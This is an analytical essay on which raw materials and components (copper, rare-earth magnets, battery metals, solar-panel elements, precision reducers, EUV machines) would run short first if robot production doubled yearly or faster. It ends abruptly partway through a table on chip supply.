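Engineers would switch to aluminium wherever they could before paying a hundred times as much for copper. An aluminium wire has 61% of the conductivity of a copper wire of the same thickness, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. Aluminium is less than a third as dense as copper, so the thicker wire weighs half as much.

One tonne of aluminium can replace 2 tonnes of copper. Replacing half of the 28 million tonnes of copper that the world uses each year would take 7 million tonnes of aluminium, a little under a tenth of current output. Smelting it would use about 105 TWh of electricity, or 0.3% of the world total.

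Overhead power lines are mostly aluminium already, because they need to be light but can be thick. Factory wiring and many transformers could also switch. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable in a factory pump but awkward in a robot's wrist. Humanoids use so little copper that they could keep using it.

Data centres are a more important exception. Thick aluminium cables block the airflow between tightly packed servers, and copper carries away heat better. S&P Global calls copper "non-negotiable" in dense AI clusters. Copper is also better for undersea cables, because seawater corrodes aluminium, and for underground lines, where space is tight.

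S&P Global thinks that companies have already made most of the feasible substitutions. That may be true at ordinary prices, but it may not hold at ten times the price, when redesigning buildings and machines would be worth the cost. Flanagan lists other substitutes, including plastic for water pipes and optical fibre for telecommunications.

### Forecast shortfalls

Forecasters expect a copper shortage even without a robot economy. In S&P Global's forecast, demand rises from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. Mines supply 22 million tonnes of that and recycling 10 million, which leaves a gap of 10 million. Data centres and their power supply account for 2.5 million tonnes of demand in 2040, up from 1.1 million. The total excludes humanoid robots, and a billion of them in use by 2040 would add about 1.6 million tonnes a year.

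The study's backers include the mining companies BHP, Rio Tinto, Freeport-McMoRan and Anglo American, the metal traders Trafigura and Gunvor, and Google. S&P Global describes the analysis as independent, but the miners would benefit from the faster permits it calls essential.

Official forecasts are less alarming but still show a gap. The IEA expects mines to fall about 25% short of what the world needs from them in 2035. A year earlier it expected a shortfall of 30%, but new projects have since advanced in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. According to *Acid test*, a summary on Mining.com, the agency expects total demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half of S&P's increase. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* reports an IEA estimate that AI data centres will use 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes in 2030. S&P's figure for that year is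 1.8 million tonnes, but it covers all data centres and the grids and power plants that serve them.

These gaps are the difference between expected demand and what companies now plan to mine. A higher price would encourage more mines and less use, so the gaps do not mean that factories will go without copper. The shortage expected for 2026 is still tiny, at about 0.5% of demand. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, forecasts a deficit of 150,000 tonnes that year, according to The Northern Miner's *RANKED*.

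Forecasters expect copper supply to grow slowly. S&P forecasts that demand will rise by only 2.7% a year, which is still faster than planned mines can supply. Global mine output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, when it was roughly half a million tonnes, and by 2.4% a year since 2010. The Congo's output has grown much faster, from about 0.35 million tonnes in 2010 to 3.2 million in 2025, but it still took nearly five years, on average, to double.

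### How long a mine takes to open

S&P Global measured the time from discovery to first output for 214 mines that have opened or have a planned opening date. The average was 17 years. This excludes stalled projects with no opening date, so the average for all deposits would be longer. The last column is an assessment of what a robot economy could change.

| Stage | Average time | What could shorten it |
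|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits | 12.2 years | Waived permits, many drilling rigs at once, deposits already explored |
| Reaching a decision to build | 2.6 years | Guaranteed finance and buyers |
| Construction to first output | 2.3 years | Robots working day and night |

Regulation probably accounts for several years of the first stage. Mines that opened in the late 2000s took 13 years, while those that opened in the early 2020s took 18. S&P notes that many people blame environmental and permitting requirements for the increase. The Resolution deposit in Arizona is still in litigation three decades after its discovery. A special economic zone that waived permits could save much of this time, but only for deposits inside the zone. Chile, the Congo and Peru mine nearly half of the world's copper, so the American and Chinese zones in *AI 2027* would need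 agreements with other governments.

Builders could also skip most exploration by starting with known deposits. Geologists have found few new ones lately, but mining companies have added about 400 million tonnes to the known copper at existing sites since 2005. Nearly half of the new supply in S&P's list of projects would come from expanding existing mines.

Money would do little to shorten the remaining delays. Copper mining and refining need about $310 billion of investment through 2040, according to *Acid test*, while the leading technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025. But a mudflow hit the Grasberg mine in Indonesia in September 2025, and its owners don't expect a full recovery until 2028 despite record copper prices. Some new mines also have to go deep underground, where only a few machines can work on a shaft at once. Smelters outside China use less than 70% of their capacity,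 so smelting is not an obstacle for now.

### Buying time by outbidding other users

A young robot economy could get copper without waiting for new mines, because it could outbid almost every other buyer. In S&P's example, a $3 billion AI data centre contains about $115 million of copper, so a tenfold rise in the copper price would add about a third to its cost. The same rise would add roughly $1,000 to the cost of a humanoid robot. It would also roughly double the price of transformers and power cables, since copper accounts for 10 to 15% of their price according to the IEA, but AI companies could probably afford that too. Home builders and makers of cheap appliances would have to switch to other materials or postpone their purchases.

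If the robot economy starts with the 1.1 million tonnes of copper a year that data centres now use, and its demand doubles every year, it would need half of the world's present copper supply after 3.7 years and all of it a year later. Nearly all further growth would then have to come from new mines, recycling or substitution. All the new mines and expansions on S&P's list would add only about 11 million tonnes a year by 2035, less than half of current mine output.

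The timing depends mainly on when construction starts. A mine that takes 2.3 years to build would be ready in time if work began within the first year or so on a deposit that geologists had already explored. If the decision to build first took the usual 2.6 years, the mine would open after 4.9 years, when the robot economy's demand had already passed the world's present supply. If demand then kept doubling every year, about four mines would have to be under construction for every one in operation, or only one if robots could build a mine in a year.

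## Rare earths, battery metals and other critical minerals

Twelve million humanoids would use less than 1% of the copper the world mines in a year, but up to a quarter of the strongest magnets it makes in a year. These magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A stronger magnet lets a smaller motor produce the same turning force, which matters in a humanoid's knee or wrist. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Most of them are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine.

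### The magnets in 12 million humanoids

Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* finds that most published estimates range from 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets per humanoid robot. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* uses 2.55 kilograms, while Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* expects about 4 kilograms in advanced models.

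According to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, 10 billion humanoids would need 186 times the world's annual magnet output. At 4 kilograms of magnets each, that implies output of about 215,000 tonnes a year. This is plausible, because the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024 would make about 320,000 tonnes of magnets if none went to other uses or was lost as scrap.

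| | Per humanoid | 12 million humanoids | Share of yearly world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 2–4.5 kg | 24,000–54,000 tonnes | 11–25% |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 0.57–1.3 kg | 6,800–15,600 tonnes | 8–18% |
| Dysprosium, or terbium with the same effect | 35–79 g | 420–950 tonnes | 9–20% |

The last two rows are based on Alden's figures. Praseodymium does much the same job as neodymium. Dysprosium and terbium keep a magnet from weakening when it gets hot, and a gram of terbium has the same effect as 2.5 grams of dysprosium. Robot makers don't publish how heat-resistant their magnets are, so Alden assumes a medium grade. One grade higher or lower would change the dysprosium needed by up to half.

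A humanoid uses more magnet material than a car, but less steel and copper. An average electric vehicle contains 1.4 kilograms of magnets, so 12 million vehicles would need only 17,000 tonnes. But vehicle motors run hotter than humanoid motors, so each vehicle needs about 1.2 times as much dysprosium as a humanoid.

*Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing* (Nandi, 2026) summarises a study of 18 materials used in drones and robots, which found the supply risks largely manageable. The study considers production of a million humanoids a year, but *AI 2027* depicts twelve times that output for the end of 2028. If that larger output doubled three times, to 96 million humanoids a year, it would use all the neodymium and praseodymium the world now produces, based on Alden's average of 0.92 kilograms per robot.

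### Mining for dysprosium and discarding the rest

Rare earths occur together in the same ore, in proportions miners can't choose. In bastnaesite, the main ore of neodymium, roughly half the rare earth content is cerium and a third is lanthanum, with only traces of dysprosium. Most dysprosium and terbium comes from southern China and Myanmar, where the metals are loosely attached to clays formed from weathered granite. IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* reports that these two countries mine about 83% of both metals.

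A shortage of dysprosium therefore leads to more mining only if the whole mixture is worth selling. The industry calls this the "basket problem". Prices within the mixture vary widely. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) lists 2025 prices per kilogram of $1.00 for lanthanum oxide, $1.71 for cerium oxide and $73 for neodymium oxide. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists $239 for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide.

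Miners would lose almost no revenue by discarding the cheap rare earths, because the four magnet metals account for 96% of the market's value. They would lose more by also discarding neodymium and praseodymium. In a fairly typical clay, the rare earths are 25% neodymium and praseodymium, 4% dysprosium and 0.7% terbium. At 2025 prices, a kilogram of the mixed oxides is worth about $34, half of it from dysprosium and terbium. A miner who sold only those two would need twice the present price for them to earn the same revenue.

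A robot maker could easily pay that. The dysprosium in an average humanoid costs about $16 at these prices, and the neodymium and praseodymium about $74. Even a tenfold rise in all of them would add only about $800 to a $30,000 robot. (Dysprosium costs much more outside China, but the conclusion would be the same.)

The amount of digging is also modest. If rare earths make up 0.1% of the clay, producing the dysprosium for 12 million humanoids would require about 20 million tonnes of clay. Copper miners process more than 200 times as much ore every year. Pollution is a worse problem. Miners often extract the metals by pumping chemicals through the ground, and the acidic liquid can contaminate rivers and soil.

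Total rare earth reserves exceed 85 million tonnes of oxides, or nearly 220 years of present output. If output doubled every year, the reserves would run out in the eighth year, two years later than copper reserves.

### China's share of processing and its export controls

China mined 60% of the four magnet metals in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the high-performance magnets, according to the IEA. The metals are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Refiners pass the dissolved mixture through a long series of tanks, each of which shifts the proportions slightly. They then turn the purified oxides into metal, which magnet makers cast, grind to powder, press and bake.

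The Chinese government has used this position several times since 2024.

| Announced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for exporting seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them | In force |
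| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery materials and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates come from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing rules never lapsed, although Johnston adds that selected exporters have begun to receive general licences. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list.

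Exports fell sharply in the first two months of the April controls, and some carmakers in other countries had to cut production or close plants temporarily. The market for the metals is worth only $6.4 billion, but the IEA estimates that the October controls, if China enforced them in full, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk.

This matters more for the scenarios than the size of the deposits. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese zones compete, so China would have a strong reason to stop exporting magnets just as the American factories needed them. Refiners outside China produce about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for 8.5 million humanoids if nobody else bought any. Dysprosium would be much scarcer, because large-scale refining of it outside China has barely begun.

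Other countries have expanded fairly quickly from a tiny base. American output of separated rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025, according to Johnston. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) also reports growth in refining outside China, though volumes are still small.

Magnet plants have taken longer. Neo Performance Materials opened one in Estonia in September 2025, a little over two years after breaking ground. MP Materials started building one in Texas in April 2022 and made its first trial magnets there in early 2025. The first stage of the Estonian plant can make 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at 4 kilograms each. Supplying 12 million would take 24 such plants.

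Companies outside China plan to mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but to turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metal and magnets. Twelve million humanoids would use about two-thirds of those 18,000 tonnes. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than a fifth of what copper needs through 2040. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than equipment and experience. Few companies outside China make the specialised furnaces, presses and separation tanks, and buyers can wait several years for delivery. Superintelligent chemists might quickly rediscover the missing know-how, but the equipment would still have to be built.

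Governments could also use stockpiles to delay shortages. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of the rare earth imports at risk would cost about $200 million a year. But a stockpile that covered a year of ordinary demand would not last long if robot output were doubling.

### Motors that use fewer rare earths

Robot makers can reduce their dependence on rare earths in several ways, but each makes the motor or the robot worse in some way. The table is based mainly on Alden's comparison.

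| Change | Saving | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Put dysprosium only where the magnet needs it most | Often half the dysprosium or more | Needs specialised equipment, mostly from China |
| Ferrite magnets, made from iron oxide | All the rare earths in the motor | Motor about 30% heavier for the same turning force, and usually larger |
| Motors without permanent magnets | All the rare earths in the motor | Constant current to hold a position, which heats the joint and drains the battery |
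| Higher gear ratios | Up to about half the magnet mass | More precision reducers |

Ferrite looks the most useful for humanoids. If motors make up a quarter of a 70-kilogram robot, replacing all of them with ferrite ones would add about 5 kilograms. Hands have no room for larger motors, but they contain only a modest share of the magnets.

Higher gear ratios let robots use smaller magnets but require precision reducers, which could also be in short supply. Many Chinese humanoids use large magnets with little gearing, while Western ones tend to use smaller magnets with precision reducers. Epoch AI considers these reducers the tightest limit on production, but Alden argues that they do not limit Western makers. If Alden is wrong, a robot economy would struggle to save on both magnets and gears in the same joint unless it accepted heavier ferrite motors.

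Rare earths are easier to replace in cars than in robots, because car motors don't have to hold a joint still against gravity. Several car models already use motors without magnets. Electric vehicles used about 30,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, enough for 9 million humanoids. The dysprosium and terbium in those magnets would be enough for 26 million. Substitution in cars and other products could free enough magnets for the first 12 million humanoids without any change to the robots, provided that the magnets were available in the country building them.

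### Lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite

Shortages of battery metals seem unlikely to delay humanoids, although S&P Global warns that they could, along with shortages of magnets. If each robot had a 1-kilowatt-hour battery like the Unitree H2's, 12 million humanoids would take 0.6% of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries that the world makes each year. Each battery needs only about 1 kilogram of lithium, nickel and cobalt. Even at Nikolic's upper estimate of 8 kilograms per robot, the total would be 96,000 tonnes, less than 3% of nickel output alone.

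Storing solar power would take far more. For the panels installed in 2025 to supply power around the clock, they would need 1,200 GWh of batteries, containing roughly 120,000 tonnes of lithium, or two-fifths of a year's output. The outputs and growth rates below are rounded from government statistics.

| Mineral | Mine output in 2024 | Growth per year, 2020–2024 | Doubling time | Battery that avoids it |
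|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 220,000 tonnes | 28% | 2.8 years | Sodium-ion, iron-air |
| Nickel | 3.7 million tonnes | 10% | 7 years | Lithium iron phosphate |
| Cobalt | 290,000 tonnes | 20% | 3.9 years | Lithium iron phosphate |
| Graphite (natural) | 1.6 million tonnes | 13% | 5.5 years | Sodium-ion with hard carbon, iron-air |

Lithium shows how quickly mining can respond to a high price. Its price rose about tenfold between 2020 and late 2022 because of demand for electric cars. Miners then opened so many new sites that the price fell by more than 80%. Output still grew by 31% in 2025, faster than the 20% growth in consumption, according to USGS (2026). Output that year was about 290,000 tonnes, three and a half times the 2020 level.

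Some of the new mines opened much faster than a typical copper mine. The Chinese company Huayou bought the Arcadia deposit in Zimbabwe in 2022 and was producing there the next year. An earlier owner had explored the deposit, so Huayou mainly had to build the mine. This supports the idea that robots could open mines quickly where geologists have finished their work. Yet even lithium production, during one of the biggest mining booms in recent decades, took nearly three times as long to double as the scenarios require.

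Grid batteries can do without nickel and cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain neither, already dominate grid storage, and their extra weight matters little because they stay in place. A humanoid robot would run for somewhat less time on an LFP battery, but robots need so little nickel that they could keep using nickel-based batteries.

Lithium would become a problem much later. The solar panels on the prairies would deliver an average of roughly 20 TW, and storing fourteen hours of that output would take 28 million tonnes of lithium. That is most of the world's known reserves and nearly a century of present output. Sodium-ion batteries replace the lithium with sodium, which is in ordinary salt. They are heavier, and companies have only recently begun to make them in large numbers, but the factories are similar to those for lithium-ion batteries.

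Graphite forms the negative electrode of most lithium batteries, at about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour. It is not geologically scarce, and manufacturers can also make it by heating petroleum coke to around 3,000°C, which takes a lot of electricity. China does most of the processing for both natural and synthetic graphite.

The three largest refining countries for each of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths held an average of 86% of refining in 2024, up from 82% in 2020, according to the IEA. Governments can also restrict supply from mines. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, has capped its annual cobalt exports for 2026 and 2027 at less than half its 2024 production.

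### Silver, iodine, caesium and tin in solar panels

New refineries outside the dominant country, stockpiles and trade agreements can relieve a shortage of dysprosium or battery graphite, but they would do little if an element's known deposits were too small. That shortage would require finding more ore, using less of the element or designing products that don't need it. A very large solar fleet would need more of several elements than known deposits contain.

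Today's silicon solar cells use silver for the thin lines that collect the current. The solar industry uses about 6,000 tonnes a year, nearly a quarter of mine production, so two doublings of panel output would use almost all the silver mined. Building 100 TW of panels would need around 900,000 tonnes, more than known reserves. Higher prices would not raise silver output much, because most silver is a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold mining.

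Copper can replace the silver in solar cells, but it needs a barrier layer because it spoils the silicon if it seeps in. At least one Chinese manufacturer, Aiko, already sells cells made with copper. A solar boom would probably push the rest of the industry to follow within a few years.

Binder's plastic solar film needs no silver in its cells, but its perovskite layers contain iodine and caesium. He calculates how much of each element the whole system, including cables and batteries, would need at several levels of average output. The last column is derived from his figures.

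| Element | For 100 TW, million tonnes | For 1,000 TW, million tonnes | Reserves, million tonnes | Output that would use up the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

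Sixty terawatts is about 16 times the world's present electricity use, so the reserves of caesium and iodine would last for the first several doublings. Binder suggests designing the film without caesium and extracting iodine from seawater. Each terawatt would require all the iodine in roughly 1,500 cubic kilometres of seawater. By Binder's own numbers, present copper reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of the land, though he expects copper to run short only after they cover most of it.

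The film's short life makes the problem somewhat worse. If it lasts one year and nobody recycles it, a fleet that doubles every year will at any moment have used twice as much iodine as it contains, so the reserves would run out one doubling sooner. Recycling would matter much more once growth slowed, since the whole fleet would still need replacing every year.

Yearly iodine production would become a limit long before reserves did. The world produces roughly 33,000 tonnes of iodine a year, while one terawatt of Binder's system needs 91,000 tonnes. Replacing the 320 GW that solar panels delivered on average in 2025 would take nearly a year's output. A robot economy would have to expand iodine production greatly before relying on this film, or keep making silicon panels in the meantime.

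### Nodules on the seabed

If robots strip-mined the seabed, as the AI Futures Project suggests, the most promising targets would be nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal oxides that lie loose on the deep ocean floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land, and 44 million tonnes of cobalt, roughly four times the reserves on land. Their 230 million tonnes of copper would add less than a quarter to copper reserves.

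The law on mining the seabed in international waters is unsettled. The International Seabed Authority regulates this mining under a United Nations treaty, but at the start of 2026 it had issued only exploration contracts and had no final rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined the treaty and has its own law from 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit within days. In January 2026 American regulators began to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. China and the Authority object that the United States has no right to license mining in international waters on its own.

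Nodules need no blasting or tunnels, so robots might collect them sooner than they could open some mines on land. But large-scale collection would require many more ships, pumps and refineries. A ship that collected 3 million dry tonnes of nodules a year would bring up about 40,000 tonnes of nickel, or 1% of world output, so doubling the nickel supply would take nearly a hundred such ships. Nodules also contain very little lithium and only small amounts of rare earths, which would need separating in the same kind of plant as rare earths from land.

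## Which input runs short first if robot output doubles yearly or faster

Seabed nodules would matter only after a robot economy had outgrown the mines on land, and several other inputs would run short long before that. A simple formula gives a rough date for each. Let *S* be the world's yearly supply of an input and *D* the amount that robots need in the first year. If demand doubles every *Td* years and supply doubles every *Ts* years, demand overtakes supply after

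*t* = log₂(*S*/*D*) / (1/*Td* − 1/*Ts*) years.

The number of years until an input runs short is the number of doublings that separate today's demand from today's supply, divided by the number of doublings by which demand gains on supply each year. If the world makes 1,000 times what the first robots need and supply stays fixed, robots that double every year will need all of it after 10 years. If supply doubles every three years, this takes 15 years. If robots double every month and supply stays fixed, it takes 10 months.

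The logarithm makes the date fairly insensitive to errors in *S*/*D*. A tenfold error moves it by only 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years in an economy that doubles yearly and about three months in one that doubles monthly.

### Counting only the robots

The first table starts from the 12 million robots a year in *AI 2027* and treats them all as humanoids. The supply of each input doubles at its industry's recent pace. For magnets, the table uses a doubling time of six years, roughly that of rare earth mining in the early 2020s.

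Electricity has to be counted separately from metal because a robot draws power for as long as it works, not just when it is built. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this draw at about 1 kilowatt per robot. If output has reached a million robots a month by doubling yearly, about 24 million robots are at work, twice the latest year's output, and they draw 24 GW. If output has been doubling monthly instead, only about 2 million are at work at that point, and they draw 2 GW.

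The table lists electricity twice. One row compares the robots' electricity use with total world generation. The other compares the electricity used by each year's additional robots with the yearly growth in world generation, about 110 GW of average power, on the assumption that this growth could speed up as quickly as solar cell production has.

| Input | Supply divided by first-year demand | Supply doubles every | Robots double yearly | Every six months | Monthly |
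|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | 1/24 | 2 years | Short at once | Short at once | Short at once |
| Sensors, screws, servo motors | 1/10 to 1/3 | Unknown | Short at once | Short at once | Short at once |
| Magnets | 4–9 | 6 years | 2.4–3.8 years | 13–21 months | 2–3 months |
| New power plants | 9 | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 2.0 years | 3 months |
| All electricity | 150–1,850 | 23 years | 7.6 years | 4.2 years | 11 months |
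| Copper | 240–480 | 29 years | 8.2–9.2 years | 4.0–4.5 years | 8–9 months |
| Aluminium | 250–360 | 16 years | 8.5–9.1 years | 4.1–4.4 years | 8–9 months |
| Batteries | 170 | 2.8 years | 11.5 years | 4.5 years | 8 months |
| Steel | 3,500 | 22 years | 12.3 years | 6.0 years | 12 months |

Other components would run short much later than the precision parts. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, according to Epoch AI, so 12 million would use about 1%. Robot output could then double six or seven times before it required all the cameras the world now makes.

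Faster doubling changes the order in which inputs run short, as well as the dates. If robots double yearly, batteries run short two or three years after copper and aluminium, because battery makers expand quickly. If robots double monthly, batteries run short slightly before the two metals, because the battery industry cannot expand much in eight months.

The column for monthly doubling is mostly a thought experiment, because a robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build. At that rate, builders would need 511 nine-month factories under construction for every one in operation. Nothing could grow that fast until construction took weeks, as in Binder's design for a plastic solar film.

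### Adding the industry around the robots

Most inputs would run short sooner than these dates because the estimates leave out the places where robots would work. The steel section counted the plants that make robots and the panels that power them, but most robots would be in mines, steelworks and construction. While they could start by taking over existing jobs, they would need machines and buildings of their own to add to production.

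Today's industry provides a rough estimate of how much equipment the robots would need. A robot working around the clock replaces about four employees, so 12 million robots replace about 48 million, or 6% of the roughly 800 million people who work in industry worldwide. Giving the robots as much equipment as the workers they replace would mean copying 6% of the world's industrial capital in a year. Robots would keep machines running for more hours, so half as much might be enough.

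If industry holds a third of the metal now in use, copying 3 to 6% of industry takes 330 to 660 million tonnes of steel, 4.5 to 9 million tonnes of copper and 11 to 22 million tonnes of aluminium. The power requirement depends on what the machines produce, so running them for longer hours doesn't reduce it. Industry uses about 1.3 TW of electricity on average, and 6% of that is 78 GW.

The robots' AI also needs data centres. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the server that stands in for about 130 employees, or 32 robots, draws about 12 kilowatts, or roughly 0.4 kilowatts per robot. Including the robots' own 12 GW, each year's 12 million robots need about 95 GW of new power.

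| Input | Robots alone, doubling yearly | With industry, doubling yearly | With industry, every six months | With industry, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision parts | Short at once | Short at once | Short at once | Short at once |
| New power plants | 5.1 years | 4 months | 2 months | 1 week |
| Batteries, if all new power is solar | 11.5 years | 11 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| Copper | 8.2–9.2 years | 1.4–2.4 years | 8–14 months | 1.4–2.4 months |
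| Steel | 12.3 years | 1.6–2.6 years | 9–15 months | 1.5–2.5 months |
| Aluminium | 8.5–9.1 years | 1.9–2.9 years | 11–17 months | 1.8–2.8 months |
| Magnets | 2.4–3.8 years | 2.4–3.8 years | 13–21 months | 2–3 months |
| All electricity | 7.6 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years | 8 months |

The timing of the steel shortage changes the most. Steel is the last input to run short when the count covers only robots, but it runs short at about the same time as copper when the count also includes the places where the robots work. New power plants run short in months rather than years. The timing for magnets hardly changes, because most of the buildings and heavy machinery contain few of them, so magnets drop from second place to near the end. The battery row includes fourteen hours of storage for all the new power. Builders could avoid most of that demand by using coal or gas plants.

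The estimate of 3 to 6% is crude. American industry uses several times as much electricity per worker as the world average, and robots might work in places with much less machinery than American or average industrial workplaces. But an error in the estimate would make power, copper, steel and aluminium all run short earlier or all run short later, so it would change the dates of the shortages much more than their order.

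### How the shortages would follow one another

The first shortage, of reducers, would last for years. Epoch AI thinks reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold in three years. Even at that pace, it would take 2.8 to 4.1 years to reach the level needed for 12 million humanoids a year.

For an input that is already short, the same formula gives the time supply needs to catch up, provided supply grows faster than demand. If demand for reducers started at 12 million robots' worth and doubled yearly despite the shortage, supply would catch up after seven years at the fast end of Epoch's range and after more than forty at the slow end. In practice, robot makers would build as many robots as the parts allowed, so the yearly doublings in the tables would begin three or four years late.

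Power, magnets and new mines would matter in the next few years. If output doubled yearly, copper, steel and aluminium would all run short within about three years of production reaching 12 million robots a year. Each shortage would make others worse, since solar farms need aluminium and smelters need power. Mining companies would need to open new copper mines by then, which means deciding to build them while reducers were still the obvious problem.

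Robots would eventually do most of the building. If 24 million robots are at work when the yearly doublings begin, there will be about 190 million three years later. If each does the work of four employees, together they will do as much work as everyone now employed in industry. From then on, past growth rates are a poor guide to supply, because robots can build mines, smelters and power plants as well as more robots. An input would not run short as long as its supply doubled as quickly as demand.

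The limits in that last period are how long plants take to build and how long each industry takes to produce its own capital. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in an economy that runs on today's solar farms, power plants take 1.6 years to produce output equal to everything that went into them, while machine tool factories take 29 days and steelworks take 19 days. Steelmakers could therefore recover from a shortage far sooner than power companies.

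This explains why Binder's transition model seems to give a different order, with electricity the slowest to double. The tables above assume that metal production grows at close to its historical rate, so metals run short early. In Binder's model, the planner redirects equipment to steelworks at once, so the metals shortage passes quickly and electricity becomes the main limit. Both results are probably right, with metals running short first and electricity becoming the main limit later.

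Binder's model leaves out the first shortage, that of reducers, because the input-output tables don't separate them from other machinery. Its robot count reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run as they would in a wartime mobilisation. The model also bases delays on build times and excludes queues, because Binder regards long waits for turbines and transformers as a sign of how many customers are in line. That is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for a while, but in the first few years the queue is a real delay unless the robot economy can pay to skip it.

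### The dispute over computer chips

Some analysts think advanced computer chips would run short before any of these inputs. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He expects that by 2028 or 2029, power and data centres will be less of a problem and the supply of EUV machines will limit AI. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

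His estimate starts from a data centre with 1 GW of Nvidia's newest chips. The data centre needs 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic chips, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million passes. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so making the chips for 1 GW keeps about 3.5 machines busy for a year.

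Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects it to make a little over 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700, enough to produce 200 GW of AI chips a year if they used the machines for nothing else. Plan A's allowance for the United States alone could involve nearly 300 GW of new chips in 2032.

Buyers could easily pay more for ASML's machines, since the 3.5 that support a $50 billion data centre cost only about $1.2 billion, but more money does little to speed up production. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from a small group of specialists, and ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers. Patel says most of them don't believe the demand is coming, and each company down the chain expands a little less than its customers ask.

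A Samsung engineer who develops AI for chip factories is even more cautious in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The engineer estimates that output of advanced chips would grow by 17 or 18% a year instead of 14% if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids were also available. Humanoids would add little because machines already do almost everything in these factories except maintenance and repairs.

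Most of the remaining delay is physical. An EUV machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have to run many batches to find out why chips fail. At the leading edge, this has historically taken one to two years. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* finds that even East Asian chip factories reach volume production only 28 to 32 months after construction starts. The engineer calls the estimate of the speed-up a guess, and it covers only the first two or three years.

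ASML's plans look faster than Patel's forecast. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, output would reach about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. Even so, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the expansion will not fully meet demand and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further.

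Binder doubts that chips would hold back the robot economy. He told a reader of his series that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. With a lead time of 30 months, yearly doubling would require nearly five chip factories under construction for every one in operation, which is affordable if chips are cheap relative to everything else. The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the limiting input after the fourth doubling, if not at the first.

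Binder's reply has the same weakness as his argument about copper, since even a cheap input can stop production if it fails to arrive. He said at the time that he had not looked into chips in detail. Later, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that chips and robots could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer.

Much of the dispute depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. The table applies the overtaking formula to the present stock of EUV machines, which could make chips for roughly 80 GW a year, and assumes that stock grows as Patel forecasts.

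| Data-centre power per robot | New chips for 12 million robots | Chips run short if robots double yearly |
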